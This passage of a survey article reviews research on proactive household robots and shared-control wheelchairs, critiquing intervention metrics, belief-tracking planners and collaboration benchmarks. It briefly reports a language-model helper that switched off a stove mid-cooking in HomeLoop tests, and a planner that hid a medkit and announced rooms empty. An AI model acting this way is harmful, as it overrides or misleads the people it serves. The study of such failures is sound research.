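Adding the penalty slightly increased the share of the helper's work that was necessary, from 0.455 to 0.498, and hardly changed the share of tasks completed, which went from 48.8% to 48.3%. A planner that knew the true goal completed 59.3%. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the helper completed only 18.1% of tasks, apparently because it learned to avoid the penalty before it learned to be useful.

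This evidence has two problems. The published definition of the necessity score counts every failed task as zero, so the score should never exceed the success rate. For the full model and several others it does, so the calculation must have differed from the definition. The more serious problem is that the test left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the simulated person could finish without help, so the helper never faced a case in which it should have done nothing throughout.

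### What the person wrongly believes

Someone who can do every step of a task may still fail because she is wrong about the facts. The *MindHelper* challenge addresses this problem by having a robot watch simulated homes and decide when to act. One type of case involves a false belief, such as David's about the apple. In the other, the robot has to infer an unstated goal from signs such as the person searching for an object or repeatedly failing at the same action. Some of the simulated people are children or wheelchair users.

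Zhang and colleagues also built MindClaw, a system for the challenge. It keeps two records. The first lists where each object is, as far as the robot has seen. The second lists where each person thinks each object is. The first record places the apple in the refrigerator, while David's entry in the second places it where he wrongly expects to find it. A robot with a single record could not represent that David is mistaken.

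A component called the Trigger chooses what to do with each new observation. It can update either record, start a reasoning step, start an action or stop. It updates the records first, then the reasoning step checks whether the mismatch blocks what the person is doing, and only then can the robot act. Some of the Trigger's choices follow fixed rules that another model extracted from earlier successes and failures, and a language model makes the rest.

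Zhang and colleagues score the timing and the result separately. The *precise intervention rate* is the share of episodes needing help in which the robot steps in during the right period. The *precise silence rate* is the share of episodes not needing help in which the robot never steps in. *Task accuracy* is the share of episodes in which the robot's actions complete the task. The researchers judged task accuracy by watching the recordings.

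| System | Precise intervention (%) | Precise silence (%) | Average of the two (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71 | 99.90 | 67.81 | 14.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59 | 99.51 | 55.05 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05 | 94.27 | 53.16 | 0.00 |
| OneThinker | 0.00 | 100.00 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 86.61 | 43.31 | 2.25 |

An intervention rate of 35.71% for MindClaw fits the published average better than the 36.63% given in the abstract. The 12.05% and 3.80% that the abstract gives as upper limits for general vision-language models are the best scores such models reached.

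The average is a lenient measure because a robot that never moves scores 50%. OneThinker, a video reasoning model, got that score by staying silent in every episode. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below 50% because it never stepped in at the right time and interrupted in about 13% of the episodes where nobody needed help.

MindClaw stays silent in 99.9% of episodes where the person doesn't need help, but even that may not be enough when need is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 episodes call for help and that, as before, wanted help gains 10 and unwanted help loses 40. MindClaw would step in correctly about 36 times, for a gain of 357. It would also interrupt about 10 of the other 9,900 episodes, for a loss of 396. The person would be slightly better off without MindClaw, even if every correctly timed action worked.

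Many of those actions don't work. MindClaw misses nearly two thirds of the episodes in which someone needs help, and it completes only about one task in seven. Its action sequences contain 5.88% of the steps in the reference solutions. The Trigger chooses the right operation about 89% of the time, but this includes the moments when the right choice is to do nothing. Excluding those moments, its accuracy falls to between 60% and 64%, depending on the language model it uses.

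Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to test what each contributed. Without the two records, the Trigger failed to start an action in 76.09% of the cases that required one, and task accuracy fell to zero. Without the extracted rules, it did nothing in 60.55% of the cases where it should have recorded what a person believed, and task accuracy fell to 3.06%. If the robot doesn't record a belief early on, it can't use that belief later to recognize that the person needs help. The separate records therefore seem necessary for this kind of help, at least in a simulator with simulated people.

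### Stepping in before it is too late

A simple threshold rule can also produce a warning too late. Caglar and Sreedharan describe a kitchen with two ovens, separated by a wall with a one-way door. The person can use either oven, but she doesn't know that there is an oil spill in front of the one beyond the door. An assistant that waits until she is more likely to fail than to succeed will warn her only after she has gone through the door. The warning keeps her off the oil, but she can no longer reach either oven.

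To estimate the probability of failure, Caglar and Sreedharan build a planning model with two copies of the kitchen, one as she believes it to be and one as the sensors show it. A plan that works in her copy can either succeed or fail in the other. The assistant treats these two outcomes as candidate goals and uses Ramírez and Geffner's goal recognition to calculate the probability of each from her steps so far.

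It then compares the cost of a warning, $c_w$, with the expected cost of one more step of silence. Let $P_F$ be the probability that her plan will fail, and $q$ the probability that the very next step ruins it, if it is a failing plan. A failure costs $c_f$. If the next step turns out to be harmless, the method assumes that the assistant will warn her then. So it should warn her now if

$$P_F\,\big[q\,c_f + (1-q)\,c_w\big] > c_w$$

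Suppose a failure is 20 times as bad as a warning. At the door, where the next step is fatal, $q$ = 1 and the assistant should warn her once $P_F$ exceeds 0.05. Further back, where the next step has a one in ten chance of being fatal, it can wait until $P_F$ exceeds about 0.34. When $q$ = 1, the rule is the same as the earlier threshold rule, with $C = c_w$ and $B = c_f - c_w$. Caglar and Sreedharan prove that their rule never warns later than the best possible policy, although it may warn earlier.

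The early-warning method was tested on four standard planning problems, with simulated people who had incomplete knowledge of the task. An assistant that waited until the person was more likely to fail than succeed was too late in about half to nearly all of the cases, depending on the problem and the planning program. The early-warning method was never too late, but it took between one and thirty minutes of computing on average, which is far too slow to help someone walking towards a door.

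There are also reasons to doubt the result. In the tests, the penalty for a failure was only twice the penalty for a warning. At that ratio, the formula can't trigger a warning until $P_F$ exceeds 0.5, which is also the simpler assistant's threshold. Yet with the more exact planner, the new method warned two to four steps earlier on average, so the program may not match the published formula. Caglar and Sreedharan also don't report how often the new method warned people who were doing fine. That rate matters because an assistant that warned everyone at the start would also have prevented every failure.

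Current general models can miss the right moment to help by several seconds. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) scores the timing of unrequested help in 60 cases, 20 each for guidance, warnings and interaction. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was off by an average of 12.56 seconds for guidance, 11.06 for interaction and 4.08 for warnings. These averages don't distinguish early help from late help. A warning that comes four seconds early may be harmless, but if it comes four seconds late, someone walking at a normal pace has already gone about five metres further.

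### Help that nobody asked for

Patel and Chernova distinguish three levels of initiative: reactive assistance, collaborative proactive assistance and unprompted proactive assistance. Only unprompted assistance, where the robot isn't even told the goal, fully spares the person from giving instructions, but it also gives the robot the most opportunities to be wrong.

Researchers had usually tested such robots by replaying a record of someone's day and checking whether the robot predicted her next action. But the person in a recording can't react to what the robot does. If it puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, she carries on as if it hadn't, so the robot never has to deal with the effects of its mistake.

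Patel and Chernova let the simulated person respond to the robot's actions. They started from several weeks of routines in three simulated households. In one version, the output of a language model (GPT-4o-mini) determined whether the person accepted what the robot had done, undid it or moved the object somewhere else. In a simpler version, the person followed a script and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them.

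Patel and Chernova measured *net actions saved*, the number of actions the robot spared the person minus the number she took to undo its work. They also counted *disturbed* actions, which she still had to do but with an object in an unexpected place. Both are percentages of the actions she would have taken alone. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier systems that predict where objects will go next, and GAP is Patel and Chernova's own system.

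| Robot | Saved, reacting person | Disturbed, reacting person | Saved, scripted person | Disturbed, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Language model alone | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of next moves | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

STREAK had an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.677 on recorded data, but only 0.002 with a person who reacted to what it did. She had to do about 160 extra actions for every 100 she would have done alone. STREAK's mistakes changed the state of the house, which led to more mistakes, and it then retrained on the results. So a good score on recordings is very weak evidence that a robot saves anyone work.

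GAP groups past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast, then learns the usual order of steps for each goal. It moves an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and the person will need the object soon. It also tracks which placements the person tends to accept and temporarily avoids repeating any they have just rejected. With these checks, GAP follows the threshold rule more closely than a system that simply performs the predicted next action.

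GAP's net saving may still not benefit the person. Patel and Chernova measure saved and disturbed actions separately because they don't know how much trouble a disturbed action causes. Dividing the actions saved by the actions disturbed gives the break-even point. With the reacting person, GAP saves 17.7 actions for every 11.7 it disturbs, so it helps her only if each disturbance causes her less than about 1.5 extra actions. Looking for a bowl that a robot has put in the wrong cupboard could easily take more than that. With the scripted person, the limit is about 3 extra actions.

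Preparing for goals the person hasn't started on is riskier than helping with her current one. In the version where the person reacts, 62% of GAP's actions for her current goal were correct, compared with 53% for future goals. At 53%, acting helps overall only if an average wrong action does no more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. The person was simulated in both versions, and nobody has checked whether GPT-4o-mini reacts to a misplaced bowl as a resident would.

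### Learning one person's routine

An empty bowl on a desk could mean that someone wants cereal or has finished it. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) try to resolve such ambiguity by having a robot arm's software learn one user's habits. Its memory is a written list of phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. Each phase has rules that link a cue to a task, and the memory lists the events that move the user from one phase to the next. About once a second, a vision-language model reads this memory and the latest camera frames, then picks one of six tasks or none. At the end of each day, it reviews the video and rewrites the memory.

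The phases help prevent unneeded assistance. A version with a flat list of rules learned to bring milk when the user was holding her bowl, so it kept proposing milk while she was eating, even though she had already poured it. The version with phases had no rule for bringing milk during the eating phase, so it correctly did nothing.

Over five recorded days, the average delay before the software first proposed the right task fell from about 5 seconds to about 1. The software also became more intrusive, correctly doing nothing in 90% of the frames that called for no help on the first day but only 74% on the fifth. The same model without a memory was still at 85% on the fifth day, but it recognized only 1% of the frames in which the user wanted milk, compared with 69% for the version with phases. Lee and colleagues report that many false alarms came when the user briefly handled a familiar object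 without going on to the next step.

Learning a routine can also make the software perform worse when the routine changes. On the first day after the user switched from cereal to vitamins, the software did worse with its old memory than with no memory at all, though one overnight update largely fixed this. All these timing results come from recordings of a single user, who couldn't react to the robot, so Patel and Chernova's warning about replayed data applies here too. The arm itself succeeded in 41 of 60 separate attempts at the tasks, but only 3 of 10 at bringing the milk.

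The software also requires the robot to leave alone any object the user is holding or touching, regardless of any estimate of need. This treats taking something out of a person's hands as so harmful that no probability of need would meet the threshold for doing it. The rule is a sensible default, since someone who is using an object is usually managing with it, but it would stop a robot from steadying a pan that was slipping from the user's grip.

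The rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, so it works only as well as the model follows it. On the first day, while writing a rule for putting the cereal away, the model rejected the end of pouring as the cue because the user would still be holding the bag. It chose the moment when she reached for the milk instead. Three days later, after a video in which she put the bag away herself, it added the end of pouring as a cue after all. The memory then contained a cue to reach for the bag when it was probably still in her hand.

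## What goes wrong when the two cannot see each other's work?

In the simulated homes of Zhang and colleagues' *MindHelper*, David is already wrong about the apple when the robot has to decide whether he needs help. A robot can also cause this kind of mistake. Suppose a technician needs a wrench from the storeroom. A robot infers this and goes to get it, but she doesn't see the robot leave. A minute later she walks to the storeroom, finds the wrench gone and searches the shelves, while the robot puts the wrench on her bench. If, to use invented numbers, her trip takes two minutes and her search takes three, she loses three minutes because of the help instead of saving two. The robot was right about her goal and her need for the wrench, but she didn't know what it had done.

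Unnoticed help can also bring the person's work to a halt. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) describe a person and a robot cooking pasta. The person can add the pasta only after the robot has salted the water and turned on the stove. The robot adds the salt while she is in another room getting the pasta. When she comes back, she can't see that the salt is in, so she waits for the robot to add it, and the robot waits because it has nothing left to do.

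Sometimes the helper undoes what the person is doing. *HomeLoop* (2026) simulates homes with a robot and connected appliances. In its tests, a helper run by the language model Gemma 4 31B switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of eight homes. The same helper had made no prohibited interventions in the house used for the main tests.

### What the person can see afterwards

Some of a robot's work leaves visible traces and some doesn't. In an example from Favier and colleagues, a robot puts sugar in a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is looking away. When he looks back, he can see that the cup has moved, but not that the coffee has sugar in it.

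Like MindClaw, their planner therefore records the person's beliefs separately from the facts. When she enters a room, the planner updates her beliefs about everything she could see from there. Her other beliefs stay as they were unless she watches something change or someone tells her about it. If an outdated belief would change what she can do next or what her action would achieve, the robot tells her just enough to prevent that.

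Favier and colleagues tested the planner on the pasta task and a box-packing task, each with 512 starting situations. In 448 of the 512, the person and the robot began with different beliefs. An older planner, built on the assumption that everyone instantly knows about every action, found a workable plan in 21.8% of cases. It always succeeded when the beliefs matched at the start, so its success rate in the other situations was about 11%. The new planner always found a workable plan, and only about 62% of its plans included a message, because looking around the room often corrected the person's beliefs. No people took part, and the new planner's perfect success rate depends on its model of what a person notices.

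A robot can also wait to act until the person is watching. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a robot and a person sorting cubes into two boxes, where cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. The person leaves to fetch a cube from the other table while the robot starts on the ones in front of it. If the boxes are transparent, she can see which box the robot has used when she returns. If they are opaque, the robot can tell her, wait for her to ask, or save one cube and put it in the right box while she watches.

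### Planning over the person's beliefs

*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) sets three requirements for unrequested help. The help should reduce the effort the person needs to reach her goal, she should be able to recognize that it does, and her total burden, including any waiting, should be as small as possible.

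In the main example, a rescue commander has to find a medkit on a floor with rooms A to E. She has a map but doesn't know which room the medkit is in, and she can't see what a robot does inside the rooms. The robot knows where everything is and has its own errand of taking a fire extinguisher to room E. It also puts the medkit in its wagon, shows her the wagon's contents in the corridor, and leaves the wagon in room E, so she can go straight there.

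If the robot did not show her the wagon, its help could be worse than no help. If the medkit was in room B and she searched the rooms in alphabetical order, she would have found it in the second room. After the robot moved it without her seeing, she would find it in the fifth.

The planner represents her belief as the set of situations she considers possible. After each robot action it works out what she would observe, $\omega_t$, and updates the set:

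$$B_t = \{\, s' : s' = \Gamma(s,a),\; s \in B_{t-1},\; O(a,s') = \omega_t \,\}$$

Here $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the situation that action $a$ produces from situation $s$, and $O(a,s')$ is what she would observe. The formula keeps every new situation that fits both her previous belief and her latest observation. If she observes nothing, her set stays the same.

The planner then simulates her response by finding a *conformant* plan, one that works in every situation in her set without further information. If she knows the medkit is in room E, the plan is a single trip, but if it could be in any of five rooms, the plan has to cover all five. A real searcher would stop once she found the medkit, so this method overstates the work she would face without help.

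There are too many possible sequences of robot actions to check them all. Kulkarni and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Each node contains the true situation and the person's belief after one sequence. The search repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Follow the most promising branches down to a node at the edge of the tree.
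2. Add a new node by trying another robot action there.
3. Simulate the person's plan from her belief at that node. The node earns a reward if she reaches her goal at a lower cost than she would alone.
4. Pass the result back up the branch, so that every node along it has an updated score.

In the first step, the search chooses the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{U}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

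where $U$ is the branch's total reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of rounds so far and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 12$. A branch with an average reward of 0.6 after ten tries scores 1.10, while one with an average of 0.4 after two tries scores 1.51, so the search tries the second one again.

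Carrying the medkit to room E in secret earns no reward, because the person's simulated plan still covers every room. Showing her the wagon shortens her plan, so branches that include this action score well. The planner then picks the sequence from the finished tree with the lowest value of $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)C$, where $k$ is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, $C$ is the cost of her part, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to her waiting.

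In six test problems, the help reduced the person's own work by between 37.5% and 80%, but these figures don't include the time she spent waiting. In one rescue problem with $\alpha = 0.2$, her part fell from 15 steps to 3, but the joint plan still took 14. In three of the six problems, the joint plan took longer than she would have taken alone, assuming each action counts as one step. With $\alpha = 0.8$, all six joint plans were shorter than working alone.

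Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the search found the best plans, but in two problems it can't have done so with $\alpha = 0.2$, because the search with $\alpha = 0.8$ found a shorter joint plan that left the person the same amount of work. Each problem took about two and a half to four minutes to compute, long enough for the technician to fetch her wrench herself. The planner also has to be given her goal, which it doesn't infer, along with how she plans and what she can see, and it assumes she is paying attention.

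### What the robot reveals and what it hides

In two online studies, participants looked at illustrated rescue scenarios and said what they thought the robot was doing. In the first study, 25 of 31 participants recognized that the robot was helping when it showed the wagon's contents, compared with 6 when it didn't. Their average rating of the workload, from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy), rose from 3.22 to 5.96. These effects are large, but the participants judged pictures and never worked with a robot.

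The method also limits information that it treats as irrelevant. The commander never learns where the medkit was originally, for example, so she has less to think about. (A later section explains why even an optimal helper may withhold information.)

The second study shows how this can go wrong. The commander's goal was to find all the medkits on the floor, one in room A and one in room B. The robot collected both, announced that rooms A to D were empty, left one medkit in room E and took the other away. The commander would find one medkit and conclude that she had them all. This met the planner's criterion for successful help because only one medkit remained on the floor, but someone who wanted all the medkits would probably not consider it help.

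In this study, 24 of 27 participants recognized the help when the robot made its announcement, compared with 6 when it didn't. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that both revealing and hiding information made the task easier. But both versions hid the same information and differed only in the announcement, so the study tested only the benefit of revealing information.

Telling the person everything would avoid such omissions, but she may stop listening. In Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, the robot predicts what the person will do with and without each fact it could share. It then scores the fact as

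$$R = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{after}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{before}}) - C$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different her predicted actions are with and without the fact, and $C$ is the cost of speaking. If no fact scores above zero, the robot has nothing worth telling her. In one example, the person opens the fridge while looking for plates, and the robot tells her that they are on the coffee table. The robot can also ask a question if the answer would change its own plan. The formula measures how much a fact changes her plan and not how much it helps, so sending her to an equally near cupboard could score as well as saving her a long trip.

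Ying and colleagues compared this robot with one that shared random facts about objects. With a simulated person, the random facts worked slightly better than silence, because some happened to be useful. With 12 human participants, they were no better than silence, because people stopped paying attention. The selective robot still gave the largest speedup.

*Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) describes another way to share what a robot is doing. While a robot fetches an object from a separate room, a device beside the user gives spoken and visual updates. If the robot fails, the device tells the user and asks for confirmation before the robot tries to recover.

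### Observing, sharing or predicting

A helper could learn about its partner by watching, by exchanging information or by predicting what the partner will do next. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) compared the three on 1,000 household tasks from *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark set in simulated houses, with chores such as taking cups to the kitchen and filling them.

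A language model played the person, and a separate copy of the same model controlled the robot. They couldn't talk, and each saw only what was in its own field of view. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Szlatincsán and colleagues switched three kinds of information on and off:

- **Partner's state:** when both are in the same room, each can see what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple, and what the other currently sees.
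- **Object knowledge:** when they are in the same room, their records of where objects are and what condition they are in are synchronized.
- **Prediction:** each model has to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The eight combinations and four models gave 32 runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the average number of simulator steps.

| Model | None | State only | Knowledge only | State and knowledge | All three |
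|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9 / 4,214 | 58.8 / 4,022 | 54.3 / 4,914 | 62.3 / 3,781 | 57.2 / 3,890 |
| Llama 70B | 76.0 / 3,056 | 76.2 / 3,425 | 76.9 / 3,041 | 77.5 / 3,095 | 72.8 / 2,849 |
| Gemini | 80.4 / 4,118 | 81.2 / 3,193 | 79.9 / 3,081 | 81.1 / 2,911 | 78.6 / 3,107 |
| DeepSeek | 82.3 / 3,857 | 83.6 / 3,112 | 82.2 / 2,951 | 82.4 / 2,794 | 80.0 / 3,551 |

Seeing the partner's state mainly reduced wasted work, such as moving things that didn't need moving. For DeepSeek, the share of unnecessary actions fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Object knowledge mainly reduced searching, cutting the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. Neither raised the success rate much. With one run per combination, differences of a point or two could be chance.

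The benefit also depended on the model. Llama 70B became no faster with both kinds of information, and Llama 8B did worst with object knowledge alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't tell which changes its partner had made, and propose labelling each shared fact with its source. That would be easy to try, but they haven't tested it.

Predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Even the best model under these conditions identified the type of action correctly only about 35% of the time. If a robot wrongly expects the person to put the cups away, it may leave them where they are, and the task remains unfinished. Seeing the person pick up a cup is much better evidence that they will put it away. Prediction lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 7.1 points, but by only 2.4 when the model also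 had the partner's state and object knowledge.

This isn't strong evidence against the goal recognition described earlier. Szlatincsán and colleagues asked language models to name one next action, not to assign probabilities to several goals and weigh the benefits of acting. The prediction instructions also made the prompt longer and added descriptions of the partner's possible actions, and either change could have affected the results.

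### Why counting completed subtasks misleads

The robot completed between 52.4% and 60.7% of the subtasks in each of the 32 runs, but it often finished first and left the simulated person working alone. In 25 runs, including all 16 without prediction, the simulated person did a larger share of its replanning after its partner had finished than the robot did.

A count of subtasks doesn't reflect how long each one takes or which ones must come last. In an invented example, a robot carries three dirty pans to the sink, taking one minute for each, and the person then washes two of them, taking five minutes for each. The robot has done three of the five subtasks, or 60%, but the person has done ten of the thirteen minutes of work. In the simulation, only the person could clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off, and these jobs often couldn't start until someone had moved the object. Szlatincsán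 and colleagues think this is a likely explanation, although the instructions also gave the person and the robot different roles.

Much of the delay came from not being able to see the whole house. The researchers measured the gap between the two agents' shares of replanning after the other had finished. When both could see everything, the gap fell from 8.1 percentage points to 3.9 for Llama 70B and from 14.5 to −1.8 for Llama 8B, where the negative value means the robot tended to finish later. Sharing state and object knowledge also narrowed the gap for all four models but barely changed the robot's share of the subtasks, so a designer who only tried to increase that share could miss the improvement.

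### What a simulated person can't show

Real people divide the work with a robot differently than simulated people do. In the tests for *PARTNR*, 129 participants controlled a character with a keyboard and mouse. They needed an average of 3,047 steps alone and 2,370 with another person controlling the robot. They needed 4,268 steps when a language model ran the robot, and 3,443 with a smaller, faster model trained for the tasks. These robots did 16% and 26% of the subtasks, compared with about 60% for robots paired with a simulated person.

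The robots slowed people down by about 40% and 13%. People still completed over 90% of the tasks because they adapted to the robots' mistakes. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better partners. But the share of the work a robot did with a simulated person did not predict well how much it would do with a real one.

Szlatincsán and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show whether people would notice the robot's work, resent finishing the job alone, or ask where the cups are. Information sharing was also perfect, because the simulator supplied the partner's exact action and instantly corrected both records of where things were. A real robot would have to recognize the action through a camera. To correct a person's memory, it would have to show or tell her what had changed, and she would have to be paying attention. Even perfect sharing would not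 have saved the technician her trip, because sharing here works only when the two are in the same room.

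## How does a powered wheelchair infer where its user wants to go?

A powered wheelchair and its user are always in the same room, so neither misses what the other does in another room. The chair still has to infer where she wants to go, mostly from small joystick movements, and respond while she is moving. A wrong guess carries her somewhere she didn't want to go, which is more serious than a household robot fetching the wrong plate.

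### What the chair can observe

A powered wheelchair has little information about where its user wants to go. The system in *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference* recorded the joystick's forward and turning commands ten times a second, along with 360 distance readings, one for each degree around the chair. The model inferred the user's intention from 20 recordings at a time, or two seconds of driving. Two seconds may be enough to tell a turn from a brief swerve, but a left turn could lead to any destination on the left.

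A map narrows the possible destinations to places such as doorways and desks. Eye movements can narrow them further. *Gaze-contingent decoding of human navigation intention on an autonomous wheelchair platform* (2021) describes a chair that identifies the object its user is looking at. Because people also look at things they want to avoid, the chair then analyses how she looks at the object to predict whether she wants to go there. Once it has a destination, the chair plans the route and steers round obstacles by itself.

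Some people who can't use a joystick drive with switches in a headrest, or by sipping and puffing on a tube. The thesis *Shared control for wheelchair interfaces* reports that these controls often cause frustration, fatigue and collisions. They also give the chair less information than a joystick does. A sip-and-puff control typically sends one of a few commands, such as "forward" or "left", so its user can't specify a direction such as 30 degrees to the left.

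The chair has no sensor for the user's destination, or for tiredness, pain or a change of mind. A short push to the left on the joystick could begin a trip to the desk or a swerve round someone's foot, or it could come from a tremor or a tired hand slipping. How much help a user wants can also change during the day, so a setting that suits her in the morning may be wrong by the evening.

Filtering out a tremor delays the chair's response to real turns. If the chair averages the joystick's direction over the last second, the rapid shaking mostly cancels out, but half a second into a real turn the average has moved only halfway to the new direction. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* recommends an indoor speed of about 5 km/h, based on tests with 20 able-bodied people in their twenties. At that speed the chair travels about 70 centimetres in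 half a second, which is a lot when a doorway is close.

*Discriminating Spatial Intent From Noisy Joystick Signals for Wheelchair Path Planning* (2018) evaluates probabilistic methods that combine the joystick signal with measurements of the chair's position to better infer where people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) want to go. ALS can gradually take away the dexterity needed to use a joystick. The chair's position helps because a push that makes sense in front of a doorway may not in front of a wall.

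### Sharing the steering

The simplest form of shared control doesn't infer a destination. The chair follows the joystick but slows down or stops if its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. It can't drive the user somewhere against her wishes, but it can stop her from reaching a place she wants to go. To work at a desk, she has to drive forward until her knees are underneath it, and the sensors may register the desk as an obstacle. Even this design therefore relies on the assumption that she doesn't want to get close to whatever the sensors detect.

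A more flexible controller looks for a movement that is close to the user's command but safer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, use one that picks the movement with the lowest cost

$$C = 1 - D + D M$$

where $D$ is the clearance from obstacles and $M$ is the mismatch with the user's command, both between 0 and 1. The lowest cost is the same as the highest value of $D(1-M)$, or clearance times agreement. Suppose her exact command would leave a clearance of 0.3, while a slightly different movement agrees with it by 0.7 and leaves a clearance of 0.9. The first scores 0.3 and the second 0.63, so the robot takes the second.

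*Blending* gives the machine a say even when no obstacle is near. The chair's movement is a weighted average:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the user has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the machine does.

In an invented example, a user wants to pull up at a desk and aims 30 degrees to the left. The chair assigns a high probability to the doorway straight ahead, so it commands 0 degrees. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the chair turns 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 0 = 9 degrees. If she pushes the joystick fully left, to 90 degrees, the chair turns 27 degrees. To turn the 30 degrees she wants, she would have to point the joystick partly backwards.

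The average of two safe directions can be unsafe. If the doorway's frame is 9 degrees to the left, the user's direction and the machine's would both steer clear of it, but the blended direction leads straight into it. A chair that blends commands therefore needs to check the blended direction for collisions.

A third approach is to plan over several destinations at once, without choosing the likeliest one first. Suppose the doorway has a probability of 0.6 and the desk 0.4. Driving straight on costs the user 8 seconds if she wants the desk, and turning left costs her 10 if she wants the doorway. Slowing down a little and following the joystick costs 1 second either way. The expected costs are 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 seconds, 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds and 1 second, so the chair should slow down and follow her, although this isn't the fastest option for either destination. Once the doorway's probability reaches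 0.9, driving straight on costs only 0.8 seconds on average and becomes the better choice. (These numbers are invented too.)

*Robot Trajectron V2* combines inference, planning and blending in a single learned model. It estimates the user's next intended action from her past movement, the surroundings and her current command, accounting for the uncertainty in each. This could suit a user whose joystick signal is noisy, because the model can then rely more on the surroundings. However, it has no separate $\alpha$ for a designer or therapist to limit, so it is harder to guarantee the user a minimum share of control.

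### When the user corrects the chair

A user's push against the chair's movement is evidence about the destination, and Bayes' rule gives how much the push should change the probability of each destination. In the desk example, suppose the chair initially assigns a probability of 0.85 to the doorway and 0.15 to the desk. It sets $\alpha$ to the difference, 0.7, so that it takes less control when it is less certain. A user going to the desk would push 30 degrees to the left with probability 0.8, and a user going to the doorway would do so with probability 0.2.

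| Corrections counted so far | Doorway | Desk | $\alpha$ | Machine aims for | Chair turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | doorway (0°) | 9° |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.17 | doorway (0°) | 25° |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 | desk (30°) | 30° |

After one correction the user has most of the control, and after two the chair is helping her towards the desk. If its belief about her destination doesn't change, the chair keeps turning 9 degrees however often she corrects it.

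The belief could even move the wrong way if the chair infers the destination from its own path. At 9 degrees, the path leads almost straight towards the doorway because the software has steered the chair there. If the software treats this path as the user's choice, the doorway's probability rises, $\alpha$ rises with it, and her next correction has even less effect. The joystick signal is better evidence because it records what she asked for before the software changed it.

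A chair can also react too strongly. If it counted all ten readings from a one-second swerve around someone's foot as separate corrections, it would give the desk a probability close to 1 of being the destination before the swerve ended.

### The CoNav Chair study

*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested blending on a real wheelchair, a commercial model fitted with a laser distance sensor, a camera and motion sensors. The user chooses a destination on a screen, the software plans a path, and she can use the joystick at any time to change the speed or direction. The chair therefore doesn't infer her destination and only has to decide how far to depart from the planned path when she pushes the joystick.

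The CoNav Chair blends paths instead of commands:

$$\hat{s} = \eta\, s_{\text{user}} + (1-\eta)\, s_{\text{plan}}$$

Here $s_{\text{user}}$ is the path her joystick commands would produce, $s_{\text{plan}}$ is the planned path, and $\eta$ is her share of the control, equal to $1-\alpha$. A controller then looks for a movement that stays close to the blended path without hitting anything, which deals with the door frame problem.

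Her share depends on $k$, the number of joystick signals she has given in a short period. The published formula is $1 - e^{k}$, which is negative for any $k$ above zero, so it can't be a share. The same formula appears in an earlier design paper by Xu and colleagues. The intended formula is probably $1 - e^{-k}$, which gives her a share of 0.63 after one signal and 0.95 after three.

Under that rule, a user who keeps pushing gets more control but never changes the destination. When she lets go, her share of control returns to zero and the chair follows the planned path again. If she has changed her mind, she has to keep pushing or pick a new destination on the screen.

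Twenty-one people without impairments, aged 18 to 45, drove a powered wheelchair along a narrow corridor from a start to a finish about 25 metres away. Eight whiteboards forced them to zigzag, and two inflatable figures stood in for pedestrians. Everyone did two runs with manual control, then two with the chair driving itself, then two with shared control.

| Measure | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
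|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (s) | 92.1 | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| Average path length (m) | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Total change of direction (radians, lower is smoother) | 11.2 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Joystick use (%) | 61.2 | – | 14.0 |
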